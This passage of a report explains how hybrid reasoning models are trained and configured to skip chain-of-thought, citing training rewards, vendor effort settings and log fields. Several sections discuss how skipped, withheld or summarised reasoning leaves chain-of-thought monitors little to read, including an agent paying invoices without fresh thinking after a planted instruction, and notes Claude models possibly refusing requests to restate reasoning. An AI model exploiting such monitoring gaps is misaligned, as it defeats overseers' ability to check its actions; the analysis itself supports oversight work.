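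The models answered directly less often outside mathematics. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, both did so for only about 16 percent of questions. Their responses were still more than 30 percent shorter, so shorter thinking must account for much of the reduction.

Zhang and colleagues also checked for mode leakage. The share of the larger model's direct answers containing words such as "Wait" rose from 0.9 to 4.2 percent. The researchers suggest that developers who want to eliminate such answers give them no reward.

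### Other ways to make thinking cost something

In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) gave the model two control tokens, one for a short answer and one for thinking. The model writes one of them first and then continues in that style. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on pairs of responses to the same question, a long one from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and a short one from a small mathematics model. The pairs made both control tokens about equally likely when reinforcement learning began, so this method did not need to force the first token.

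A correct short answer earns 1, a correct answer with thinking earns 1 − γ, and any wrong answer earns −1. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount for having thought. If p is the chance of being right with a short answer and q is the chance with thinking, the average rewards are 2p − 1 and (2 − γ)q − 1. The short answer pays when:

p > (1 − γ/2) × q

With γ at 0.1, for example, the short answer must be right at least 95 percent as often as the answer with thinking. The easy query in the earlier table meets this threshold, since 0.90 is more than 0.95 × 0.93 ≈ 0.88, but the hard query does not. If the model can't solve a problem in either mode, the reward favors neither, because a wrong answer earns −1 in both.

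The trained model, which has 1.5 billion weights, used extended thinking on every AIME problem, 52 percent of MATH500 problems, 26 percent of problems in an algebra set and 13 percent of GSM8K problems. Its responses were 55 to 67 percent shorter than the original model's on all four benchmarks. On AIME, this reduction came entirely from shorter thinking. Accuracy changed by about a point or less on three benchmarks but fell from 86.1 to 81.8 percent on MATH500. Fang and colleagues think part of this drop came from the practice on paired responses, which had already weakened the model slightly.

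*Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method with two stages. First, the researchers fine-tuned models on 1.7 million examples, with thinking for mathematics, code and science and direct answers for simple everyday queries. Reinforcement learning followed, on about 76,000 queries. For each query, the model wrote two responses in each mode, and the method gave two kinds of reward:

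- **Between modes.** Both responses in the mode with the higher average score earn 1, and those in the other mode earn 0. The direct mode gets a head start, δ, which the researchers set to 0.2.
- **Within each mode.** The better of the two responses earns 1 and the other earns 0.

The first reward affects only the token that sets the mode, while the second affects the whole response. A narrow win for one mode counts as much as a wide one. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, two responses can only average 0, 0.5 or 1, so giving direct answering a head start of 0.2 only breaks ties in its favour.

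The version with 7 billion weights averaged 63.1 across nine benchmarks, compared with 56.4 after the first stage alone and 56.8 for a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size. On AIME 2024, it scored 66.7 percent, compared with 55.5 percent for the DeepSeek model. The researchers report how often their models used extended thinking but give no overall figure for tokens saved.

They also measured how often the models chose the right mode. For each MATH500 problem, they scored several responses in both modes and counted the higher-scoring mode as right, or the shorter one if the scores were close. The larger model's success rate rose from 34.2 to 71.9 percent during reinforcement learning. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, reached only 54.4 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. During training, the larger model came to think less often on these problems and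 the smaller one more often, which makes sense if a weaker model needs extended thinking more.

### Penalties for the wrong choice

The fourth method comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Lou, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *AdaCoT*, decided in advance which queries deserve thinking. A separate language model labelled each training query according to a written list of criteria, such as whether the query needs several steps of reasoning or can be answered from basic facts. The reward then subtracts penalties from a score for the quality of the response:

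reward = quality − α₁ × (missing reasoning) − α₂ × (needless reasoning) − γ × (format error)

Each term in brackets is 1 if the fault occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Here γ is only the weight on formatting mistakes, and the researchers set it to 1. They trained four versions of an in-house model with 150 billion parameters, each with different penalties, and compared them on 15 benchmarks with models that always or never used extended thinking.

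| Version | Penalty for missing reasoning (α₁) | Penalty for needless reasoning (α₂) | Responses with thinking (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never thinks | – | – | 0 | 47.7 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 43.1 | 59.7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 53.3 | 62.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 65.4 | 64.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 67.7 | 64.4 |
| Always thinks | – | – | 100 | 65.0 |

Versions 3 and 4 scored, on average, within a point of the model that always thinks, while skipping about a third of the thinking. But a penalty can affect one kind of task more strongly than the averages show. On a benchmark of real software faults reported on GitHub, version 3 used extended thinking on 94.2 percent of the problems and solved 37.6 percent. Version 1, which differs only in its lower penalty for missing reasoning, used it on 1.6 percent and solved 28.8 percent.

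The penalties also don't reliably control how often the model thinks. Version 4 thought most often on the benchmarks, but in a set of 1,000 everyday prompts it thought on only 37 percent of those labeled as needing it, compared with 80 percent for Version 2.

Lou and colleagues then ran version 2 on a sample of ByteDance's real traffic. It thought before 3.2 percent of responses on phones and 12.5 percent on computers, and its responses used about 70 percent fewer tokens than those of the model that always thinks. The paper doesn't report how good these responses were, so the evidence on quality comes from the benchmarks. The 3.2 percent figure matters most to an overseer, because a chain-of-thought monitor would have had nothing to read in about 97 percent of the phone responses.

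In a further experiment, the researchers told the trained models in the system prompt to think every time. All four versions did so and scored between 64.8 and 65.7, about the same as the model that always thinks. They had learned to skip reasoning but could still reason when told to, so a developer can train a model to think less often and still require thinking where it matters.

In the other, the model wrote a sentence about the query's difficulty before deciding whether to think further, such as "This is a straightforward question about X, I think I can answer directly." Before any reinforcement learning, this raised the share of correct choices on the everyday prompts from 79.5 to 85.8 percent. It would also have left a short record of why the model skipped its reasoning. The researchers dropped the idea because too few responses involve thinking to justify adding a sentence to every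 response.

### Why training can collapse into one mode

All of these methods have to prevent mode collapse, in which a model ends up using the same mode for every query. Once a mode disappears from the training samples, the model can no longer learn when that mode is useful.

A model can be stuck in one mode from the start of training. When Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary GRPO, the method Qwen used, the model never produced a direct answer to learn from. Its responses to MATH500 shrank to about 3,500 tokens and then grew again. AdaptThink eventually brought them below 2,000 by forcing the first token of the response.

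Fang and colleagues found that a model starting with both modes can still lose one because GRPO averages the learning signal over all the tokens in a response. The single control token that sets the mode therefore has little influence, and even less in a long response. Its weight is 1/100 in a response with 99 other tokens, and 1/10,000 in a thinking response with 9,999 other tokens, so the model learns about the short mode a hundred times faster per response. In their experiment, the number of long responses fell below ten within 120 training steps, and the model gave short answers to both easy and hard problems.

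To fix this, the researchers took the control token out of the average and gave it a fixed weight of 1/1000, whatever the length of the response. The model then thought more often at first, because its short answers were still poor. As those improved, it moved the easier problems back to the short mode. The weight has to stay small, because when the researchers raised it to 0.5, the model settled on a mode for each problem before its short answers had time to improve.

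Lou and colleagues saw the opposite collapse. They began reinforcement learning with a stage on mathematics alone, where thinking almost always helps. After this stage, the model used extended thinking on all 1,000 everyday prompts, though only half needed it. They fixed this by excluding the token that decides the mode from the training signal during the mathematics stage. The model could then improve its reasoning without changing when it reasoned, and it chose the correct mode on 81 percent of the prompts rather than 51 percent.

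*Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* uses two safeguards. The model learns both modes in the first stage, before it has to choose between them, and reinforcement learning always samples the same number of responses in each mode.

Collapse also matters to anyone relying on a chain-of-thought monitor, because a model that always answers directly produces no reasoning to monitor. A developer might notice a collapse into constant thinking from the higher bill. A collapse into direct answers could go unnoticed, because it would save money and, if the benchmarks were easy enough, accuracy might barely change.

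### Prompting, routing and second attempts

The 2025 methods are hard to compare because each group used its own models and benchmarks. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three general strategies under the same conditions, on six models with 2 billion to 1.1 trillion weights. Its five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and programming.

In prompting, the system prompt tells the model to judge each problem's difficulty and to keep its thinking block empty or brief on simple ones. In routing, the model first classifies the problem in a separate short call, and the software then sets the mode. The third strategy, called speculative, switches to thinking when a direct answer shows signs of uncertainty. In this implementation, the model finishes the direct answer first. The software then looks for words such as "hmm" or for tokens where the model's probabilities were widely spread.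 If it finds enough, it discards the answer and has the model start again with thinking.

The table gives average accuracy in percent, with average output tokens in brackets, before any special training. The last column uses the version that checks the probabilities.

| Model | Always thinking | Always direct | Prompting | Routing | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.8 (26,600) | 18.7 (14,000) | 13.2 (29,200) | 14.0 (24,700) | 14.1 (35,300) |
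| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9 (16,400) | 42.4 (5,500) | 47.6 (12,400) | 44.1 (14,300) | 45.8 (21,200) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 36.4 (19,700) | 24.5 (800) | 32.9 (4,000) | 29.2 (9,100) | 36.8 (20,400) |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 51.5 (13,500) | 27.0 (900) | 46.3 (8,200) | 39.2 (7,400) | 43.9 (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.4 (3,200) | 63.7 (1,700) | 74.7 (3,300) | 68.9 (2,700) | 75.8 (4,200) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.9 (8,900) | 72.3 (2,400) | 80.8 (7,400) | 77.8 (7,400) | 74.5 (10,300) |

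Ning and colleagues conclude that prompting offers a "win-win" of higher accuracy and fewer tokens. Their results support this for only two of the six models, Qwen3.5-9B and Kimi-K2.5. For gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B, prompting saved many tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.5 and 5.2 points compared with constant thinking. Routing saved tokens on every model but lowered the accuracy of those same two models even more than prompting did. The speculative strategy used more tokens than constant thinking on five of the six models, because the model often had to answer twice.

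The always-thinking baseline is also peculiar, because both Qwen models did better with thinking always off than always on. For the 9-billion-weight model, the difference came mainly from programming, where it scored 35.9 percent on one set of problems without thinking and 21.6 percent with it. The researchers capped responses at 32,768 tokens and always took the most probable next token, so some long chains of thought may have run out of space or repeated themselves. If so, constant thinking is easier to beat on these models than it should be.

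Training helped the router most. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with supervised fine-tuning, preference pairs and GRPO. After GRPO, the router used 65 percent fewer tokens than it had before training, and accuracy stayed at about 44 percent. Across all three strategies, training changed accuracy by little more than a point, so it mostly taught the model when to skip reasoning.

They also retested AdaptThink on this newer model. AdaptThink cut tokens by 21 percent compared with constant thinking, about half the saving that Zhang and colleagues had reported, and scored 45.0 percent. The plain prompt cut tokens by 24 percent and scored 47.6 percent without any training. This suggests that the 2025 results depend heavily on the model and the task, but it doesn't refute them, because the new benchmarks were harder and more varied. Two methods from 2026, both listed by Ning and colleagues,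 continue these approaches. ACPO trains the model's own decision with reinforcement learning, and CP-Router uses uncertainty to choose between two separate models.

The comparison covers only single questions with checkable answers. It doesn't include agents, which may choose a mode many times in one task and act on the results.

### Switching within one response

Choosing one mode at the start is crude, because a long solution usually contains both hard and routine steps. *MixReasoning* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model change its level of detail as it writes. It uses a small add-on to the model's weights, trained to make the reasoning concise. Software can change the add-on's strength at any token, so one response can alternate between detailed and concise reasoning.

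The software switches modes based on the model's confidence in its next token. At each position, it calculates the negative average of the logarithms of the top candidates' probabilities. Two candidates at 0.99 and 0.01 give about 2.3, while two at 0.5 each give about 0.7, so a higher number means the model more strongly prefers one continuation. The software averages this number over a window of recent tokens. If the average falls below a threshold, the software deletes the last window of text and has the model rewrite it in detail. When the average rises above a second, higher threshold, the model becomes concise again.

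On four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion weights, switching this way cut average tokens by 23 to 28 percent across mathematics and science benchmarks, and average accuracy rose by less than a point. Constant conciseness did much worse. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 64.7 percent with ordinary reasoning, 67.3 percent with switching and 52.1 percent with constant conciseness, even though switching used slightly fewer tokens than constant conciseness. The gain over ordinary reasoning is less than one problem out of 30, but the gap between switching and constant conciseness is large enough to show that accuracy depends on where the model reasons in detail.

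The MixReasoning model in *HRBench* used 20 percent more tokens than constant thinking, which seems to contradict this. However, Ning and colleagues had replaced its switching method with their own, which finishes a direct answer and then starts again, so their result is weak evidence about the original method.

Unlike the other methods, MixReasoning leaves an overseer some reasoning to read in every response, because even its concise passages are part of a chain of thought. But it puts the detail in steps where the model is unsure, so a harmful step that the model takes confidently may get only a few words.

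### What the rewards measure

The rewards in these methods combine a measure of answer quality with a penalty for thinking or length. AdaptThink and Thinkless measure quality by correctness alone. AdaCoT and the two-stage method use correctness where a program can check it, and otherwise a score from a model trained on human preferences. In *HRBench*, the GRPO reward is 1 for a correct answer plus up to 0.5 for brevity, so a correct response half as long as the usual thinking response earns 1.25.

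None of these formulas has a term for how much harm a wrong or ill-meant answer could do. A preference score may be lower for an answer that looks harmful, but it doesn't estimate the damage from acting on that answer. AdaCoT's labels don't account for this harm either, because the written criteria concern only the difficulty of the question. A request to approve a payment could meet several of the criteria for a direct answer, such as being simple and having an obvious solution.

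Adding such a term would be easy on paper. If a developer gave each query a cost c for a wrong answer, AdaptThink's rule would favour a direct answer when:

δ > c × (chance of being right with thinking − chance of being right directly)

For the easy query, the gap between the two chances is 0.03. With c = 1 and δ = 0.05, the model should answer directly, as before. With c = 10, the right-hand side becomes 0.30, so the model should think. The developer would still have to estimate c for every training query, which is much harder than checking a mathematics answer.

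Even then, the formula would count only mistakes. If the model is equally likely to be right in both modes, the gap is zero and the rule selects a direct answer however large c is. Keeping a chain of thought for such a decision would require a reward for the written reasoning itself.

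## How deployed products decide whether to think

Whether a model thinks in a commercial product depends only partly on its training. The company that runs the model limits which settings it accepts, and organisations that send it requests from their own software choose among those settings. The wording of a request can also make the model more likely to think or to answer directly. Anthropic and Google began with token budgets, and OpenAI began with a router. All three now mostly offer effort levels, which leave more of the choice to the model.

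### Claude's move from budgets to effort levels

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, customers chose the mode by turning extended thinking on or off and setting a thinking budget. Some older Claude models still work this way. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* gives an example with a budget of 10,000 tokens within a 16,000-token cap on the whole response. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that under this older method, the API (the interface other software uses to reach the model) requires the model's latest turn to start with a thinking block.

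Adaptive thinking, which arrived with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, dropped the requirement to set a thinking budget. Opus 4.6 still accepted a budget, but Anthropic's *Effort* describes the budget as deprecated on that model and unavailable on Opus 4.7. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide for customers using Claude through Amazon's cloud, recommends the change because adaptive thinking "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed budget, but it gives no figures. Customers initially had to turn adaptive thinking on, but it has been on by default since the Claude 5 models.

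The main control is now the effort level. Anthropic describes the five levels as follows:

| Effort level | Effect on thinking |
|---|---|
| low | Claude keeps thinking to a minimum and skips it for simple tasks where speed matters most. |
| medium | Claude thinks a moderate amount and might skip thinking for simple queries. |
| high | Claude thinks on most requests that benefit from it, and reasons deeply on complex tasks. |
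| xhigh | Claude thinks more readily and in greater depth than at high. |
| max | Claude thinks most readily and in the greatest depth, with no limit on length. |

The default is high on most models and medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

Even at the max level, the model decides for each request whether to think. Anthropic states that "No level guarantees a thinking block on every request." In a tool-use loop, where an agent calls a tool, receives the result and continues, the model usually does most of its reasoning in the first request after a new user message. Later requests that only handle tool results may involve no thinking, even at xhigh and max. The model also tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer.

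Suppose a company asks an agent to pay its outstanding invoices. The agent might think carefully at the start, open an invoice with one tool and then issue the payment with another. It can skip thinking before the payment because that step follows a tool result. Its earlier reasoning may still apply to the payment, since recent Claude models keep earlier thinking blocks in context. But that reasoning can't have taken into account anything the agent first saw in the invoice, such as a changed account number or a planted instruction. Thinking is even less likely by the fiftieth invoice, because the conversation is long by then.

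Older guidance was firmer about when Claude thinks. A table in the AWS guide states that Claude "always thinks" at the high and max settings, although the text above it says "almost always". Anthropic also used "almost always" for the Opus models from 4.6 to 4.8. The newer wording may reflect a change in the models as well as more careful writing, but a customer who relied on the AWS table would have expected a chain of thought that the current models don't guarantee.

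Effort also affects the rest of the response. Anthropic says that at lower levels Claude tends to make fewer tool calls, act without introducing the action, and confirm the result tersely. A customer who lowers the effort level to save money may therefore lose some of the visible explanation along with the thinking block, which would also leave less text for an action-only monitor to check.

### When a customer can turn Claude's thinking off

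The newest large Claude models, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, reject any request to disable thinking, according to Anthropic. Haiku 5.5 accepts such a request at high effort or below. Sonnet 5.5 rejects it, but at the same effort levels it accepts the "between_tools" setting, which turns off thinking at the start of a response. With this setting, the model still returns short progress updates between tool calls.

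Removing the switch stops customers from choosing direct-answer mode for every request, but the model can still choose it for any one of them.

Customers can also lose the thinking block by accident when they force a tool call, which some Claude models allow. Forcing a call is useful when software needs a command rather than text, but the response then starts with the tool call and has no thinking block, even if thinking is on. Anthropic's list of models that don't support forced calls includes Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 but not Haiku 5.5. To let the model think before it acts, Anthropic advises customers to leave the choice of tool to the model and explain in the prompt when to use the tool.

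If a customer's software switches thinking on or off between a tool call and its result, Anthropic's API disables thinking for that request without returning an error. Anthropic tells customers to check the response for thinking blocks to see whether thinking was active.

### Prompts that raise or lower thinking

The wording of a prompt can also change how often Claude thinks. To reduce thinking, Anthropic suggests telling the model in the system prompt to think only when it will meaningfully improve the answer, and adding "When in doubt, respond directly." To increase it, Anthropic suggests telling the model that the task involves multistep reasoning and asking it to think carefully.

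Ending a message with "Please think hard before responding" also encourages the model to think on that turn, while "Answer directly without deliberating" discourages it. Anthropic suggests that the software running an agent could add the first phrase to planning steps and the second to routine confirmations. This saves tokens, but a routine confirmation may be the step where the agent commits to a payment or a deletion.

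Prompting is less dependable than changing the effort level. Results can depend on the exact wording, and on Haiku 5.5 the phrase meant to discourage thinking doesn't reliably reduce it. Anthropic advises customers to run a sample of their own traffic with and without the added text and compare how often thinking blocks appear. The phrases work in the user's message, so people using a customer's product could presumably type them, whatever the customer wrote in the system prompt.

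### OpenAI's router and the "none" setting

In August 2025, OpenAI used a separate router, described earlier, to decide whether a request went to GPT-5's reasoning model. The router decided before either of the two models began to answer, so OpenAI could in principle have added a rule that always sent certain kinds of request to the reasoning model. Adaptive thinking has no separate step where such a rule could be added, because the model makes the decision as part of its own output.

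Customers who used OpenAI's reasoning models through the API set an effort level instead. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, all models before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium effort and could not turn reasoning off. GPT-5.1 added a default setting, "none", which turned reasoning off but still allowed tool calls. A customer who moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 without specifying an effort level would therefore have gone from medium reasoning to none, and its agents would have kept making tool calls.

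OpenAI's reasoning levels run from "none" through "minimal", "low", "medium", "high" and "xhigh" to "max", but each model accepts only some of them. OpenAI now recommends "none" for tasks where speed is critical and reasoning doesn't help, such as voice, fast information retrieval and classification. For GPT-5.5, it advises customers to try "low" first.

OpenAI's main GPT-6 models no longer accept requests that set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November 2026 (Mynavi News, *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上*, 2026), both reject the setting, as do the earlier GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still accept "none". Luna is the fastest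 and cheapest of the family, and OpenAI recommends it for focused, high-volume tasks.

For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the choice of interface can also determine whether the model thinks. OpenAI offers two, Responses and Chat Completions, and recommends Responses for reasoning models. In Chat Completions, these two models can call tools only if the customer sets effort to "none", so an agent that uses them there makes every tool call without a chain of thought.

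### Google's budgets and levels

Google first used token budgets to control thinking. On Gemini 2.5 models, a customer can set a limit in tokens or let the model decide how much to think, up to 8,192 tokens by default. Google calls this a soft limit, so a chain of thought can exceed it. Google Cloud's *Thinking* lists budgets of 1 to 24,576 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 128 to 32,768 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Setting the budget to 0 turns thinking off on 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite, but customers can't turn it off on 2.5 Pro.

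Google Cloud warns in its documentation that with the thinking budget set to 0, "reasoning-style text might still be present in the model's output." Wang and colleagues measured this behavior, called mode leakage, in Qwen3.

Google replaced thinking budgets with thinking levels when it released Gemini 3. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) describes the setting as a control on the maximum depth of thinking. The lowest level, minimal, is the closest setting to a budget of zero. *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese version of Google's guide, says that minimal amounts to no thinking for most queries, though the model may think a little on complex coding tasks. Customers who select it therefore can't tell in advance whether a given request will produce any reasoning.

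Some models no longer offer the minimal setting. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists low, medium and high for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, with medium as the default. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, still offers minimal and uses it by default. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer let users turn thinking off in their most capable models, but still allow it in smaller models built for large volumes of routine work.

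### The controls compared

The table covers recent models from each company and one older Gemini model that still takes a budget.

| Models | Who chooses the mode | What a customer can force | What the API returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 | The model, guided by effort level and prompt | Neither mode | An empty thinking block by default, or a summary on request; no block if the model skips thinking |
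| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The same | No thinking at the start of a response, at high effort or below | The same, plus progress updates |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | The same, unless the customer turns thinking off | Direct answers, at high effort or below | The same as Opus 5.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | The customer sets a level and the model adjusts the amount | No direct answers, because the models refuse "none" | A summary on request |
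| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | The same, unless the customer selects "none" | Direct answers | A summary on request, if the model reasons |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The model, within the budget | Direct answers, with a budget of 0 | A summary on request |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | The model, guided by a level | No direct answers, because low is the lowest level | An encrypted signature, with a summary on request |

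Several of these models let customers turn thinking off, but Claude has no setting that guarantees it will think. OpenAI's and Google's models also adjust how much they reason based on the difficulty of each request, even at a fixed reasoning level, so the level indicates only roughly how much reasoning to expect.

### Reasoning the model never wrote and reasoning the customer can't see

When a response includes no readable reasoning, the model may have answered directly without writing a chain of thought, or it may have written a long one that the company running the model didn't pass on.

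The setting for whether a model reasons is separate from the setting for whether its reasoning is shown. Vercel, whose gateway passes requests on to models from many companies, lets customers use one setting to request that reasoning be on or off and another, called "exclude", to leave reasoning out of the response. "Exclude" doesn't turn off the model's internal reasoning, and turning reasoning on doesn't guarantee that the customer will receive any of it as text.

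| Situation | What the customer can read | What the company running the model can read |
|---|---|---|
| The model skipped thinking | The answer and tool calls | The same |
| The model thought, but the API left out the text | The answer, tool calls and a count of thinking tokens | The full chain of thought |
| The model thought, and the API returned a summary | The above, plus the summary | The full chain of thought |
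| The customer runs a model with downloadable weights | The full chain of thought | Nothing, since the customer runs the model itself |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold the full text of their models' reasoning from API customers. Anthropic says no display setting returns the raw chain of thought and that summaries help prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models are an exception, because whoever runs them can show users the raw text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how, and adds that OpenAI's hosted models won't offer this for the time being.

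By default, the API for recent Claude models doesn't give the customer even a summary of the reasoning. It returns a thinking block with an empty text field and a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer sends the signature back with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier thoughts. If the model skipped thinking, the API returns no thinking block. Someone reading a Claude log can therefore usually tell whether the model skipped thinking or its reasoning was withheld, provided the customer's software saved the empty blocks.

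It is harder to tell how much Gemini has reasoned. According to Google, every thought step includes a signature, even when the model did very little reasoning. The summary may be empty because the customer left summaries off, the request was too simple to need much reasoning, or the thought was an image. An empty summary could therefore accompany a long chain of thought or almost none.

A summary of the reasoning gives the customer more information, but a different model writes it. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas. That may be enough for a customer trying to understand a wrong answer, but a chain-of-thought monitor often depends on a single revealing sentence, which a summary could leave out. Anthropic also returns some passages only in encrypted form, for safety reasons. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the visible answer may not help either, since several recent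 Claude models might treat the request as an attempt to extract their reasoning and refuse.

The company running the model can monitor withheld reasoning much better than its customers can. OpenAI, for example, monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment and triggers alerts when necessary. The monitoring is asynchronous, so it doesn't delay the response. A hospital or a bank using the same model can check only the answers, the tool calls and any summaries it asked for.

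Anthropic may not keep the full text, however. Under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, it doesn't store the data a customer sends once the API has returned its response. The encrypted copy in the customer's records may then be the only one left. If an investigator later wanted to know why an agent made a payment, the customer would need Anthropic's help to read that copy.

When the model skipped thinking, even an investigator with full access to both companies' records would find only the request, the answer and the tool calls.

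### What a log can show

All three companies report how many thinking tokens the model generated, even when they withhold the text. This count is the simplest way to tell which mode the model used.

| Company | Name of the count | Example | How it relates to output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | thinking_tokens | 312 thinking tokens, 348 output tokens | Included in output tokens |
| OpenAI | reasoning_tokens | 1,024 reasoning tokens, 1,186 output tokens | Included in output tokens |
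| Google | total_thought_tokens | 297 thought tokens, 171 output tokens | Separate from output tokens |

The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. An organisation that uses several companies' models has to allow for the difference in the last column: Anthropic and OpenAI include thinking tokens in output tokens, but Google counts them separately. Dividing thinking tokens by output tokens gives the share used for thinking in Anthropic's example (90 percent) and OpenAI's (86 percent), but an impossible 174 percent in Google's. Adding Google's thinking tokens to its output tokens before dividing gives the correct share, 63 percent.

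The settings in a log are a less reliable guide. A Claude request at high effort may have produced no thinking, for the reasons given above. On supported GPT-6 models, a customer can raise or lower effort partway through a conversation without changing the original request. OpenAI notes that the response still reports the original level, so a log might record low effort for a response the model wrote at high effort.

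Counting thinking blocks can also overestimate how often several recent Claude models reason, because their progress updates arrive as thinking blocks too. These updates tell the person watching an agent what the model just found and what it will do next. Anthropic describes them as notes for that person rather than reasoning, so they are closer to the explanations in a visible answer than to a chain of thought. If the customer has asked for summaries, the updates and the reasoning look the same.

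The thinking-token count also has to be recorded separately for each request. An agent's task may involve dozens of requests, and a total of 5,000 thinking tokens could all come from the first one. Only the individual counts would show that the model used no thinking tokens in the request that issued a payment. Even these counts don't explain why the model answered directly, and when it did think first, the customer may be unable to read what it wrote.

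## How behaviour differs between the two modes

Hybrid models allow a cleaner test of the effect of thinking, because researchers can give the same weights the same tasks twice and change only the mode. A reasoning model and an ordinary chat model usually also differ in size, data and training, so comparing them can't isolate that effect. The hybrid test is still imperfect, because mode leakage can put reasoning into a supposedly direct answer, and a prompt or token limit can favour one mode over the other.

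Most comparisons in this section use Qwen models, so their results may not hold for Claude, GPT or Gemini. They measure how well a model behaves in each mode, not how easily a monitor would notice bad behaviour.

### Acting in a game

Thinking made a large difference in a cooperative game that Li, An and Du (2026) describe in *SANZARU*. Three agents, all running the same language model, must defuse a simulated bomb. One can see the bomb and speak but cannot hear. Another holds the manual but can communicate only through hand signs. The third can cut the wires but cannot see them.

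In a simple puzzle, the first agent reports the colour of a light, the second looks up which wire to cut and signs the answer back, and the first passes it on to the third. The signs have no meaning at the start, so the team has to invent a code as it plays. A wrong action ends the game immediately. The team also loses if it runs out of rounds, and nobody tells the agents how many they have.

The researchers ran Qwen-3.8-Flash through the same 216 games in three settings:

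| How the game ended | Thinking off | Thinking capped at 4,096 tokens | Thinking uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 44 (20.4%) | 66 (30.6%) | 129 (59.7%) |
| Wrong action | 97 | 109 | 27 |
| Out of rounds | 75 | 41 | 60 |

Capped thinking produced 22 more successes but also 12 more wrong actions. It mainly got more teams to act, reducing the number that never attempted an action from 71 to 36. The actions themselves improved only slightly. Among games that ended in success or a wrong action, the share ending in a wrong action fell from 69 to 62 percent with capped thinking, and to 17 percent with uncapped thinking.

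The success rate alone does not show this pattern. If a wrong action does far more harm than a missed deadline, as it might when an agent deletes files, the capped setting could be worse than no thinking at all. The uncapped setting was better on both counts, though 51 teams still ran out of rounds without attempting anything.

Uncapped thinking helped most on the harder puzzles, where a team often has to get several actions right while the bomb keeps changing. The success rate on these puzzles was 8.3 percent with thinking off, 12.5 percent with capped thinking and 50.0 percent with uncapped thinking.

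Even with thinking off, the prompt instructed each agent to explain its thinking in plain prose before issuing commands, and described a reply with only commands as incomplete. This complicates the comparison because the "off" setting included some written reasoning, and a model that issued only commands might have done worse.

The experiment also shows why rankings of different models can mislead. To save money, Li and colleagues turned thinking off for three of the seven models they ranked. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 29.2 percent of games without thinking and GLM-5.3-Flash in 62.5 percent with it, but those figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the mode. Qwen-3.8-Flash finished last with thinking off, though its uncapped score would have put it third.

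### When a token limit favours direct answers

Direct answers can outperform extended thinking when a customer limits the length of the whole response. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Nie, Liu and colleagues gave the reasoning and the final answer a shared limit, so a long chain of thought could use up the space the answer needed. They tested Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 grade-school problems in the GSM8K test set.

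| Limit on the whole response | Accuracy answering directly (%) | Accuracy with thinking (%) | Thinking responses that finished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 87.5 | 18.0 | 1.4 |
| 512 tokens | 93.1 | 56.9 | 37.4 |

The two modes reached about the same accuracy at 2,048 tokens, where thinking used an average of 744 tokens and direct answering 153.

The model's reasoning was rarely at fault. At the 512-token limit, it got 99.0 percent of the problems right when its response finished and 31.8 percent when the limit cut the response off. (A program looked for a usable answer in the unfinished text.) Nie and colleagues combine these figures in a formula:

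accuracy with thinking = F × a + (1 − F) × c

F is the share of responses that finish, a is the accuracy of those responses, and c is the accuracy of the ones the limit cuts off. At 512 tokens, this gives 0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318 ≈ 0.569, which matches the table.

The formula also shows when thinking catches up. If d is the accuracy of direct answers, the two modes are equal when:

F = (d − c) / (a − c)

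With the 512-token figures, F is about 0.91, so roughly nine in ten thinking responses would have to finish. This is only an estimate, because raising the limit also changes a and c. One reason is that chains for easier problems tend to finish first.

Harder problems require more tokens. On MATH500, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, direct answers were right 68.4 percent of the time and answers with thinking 54.8 percent. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy with thinking rose to 71.0 percent.

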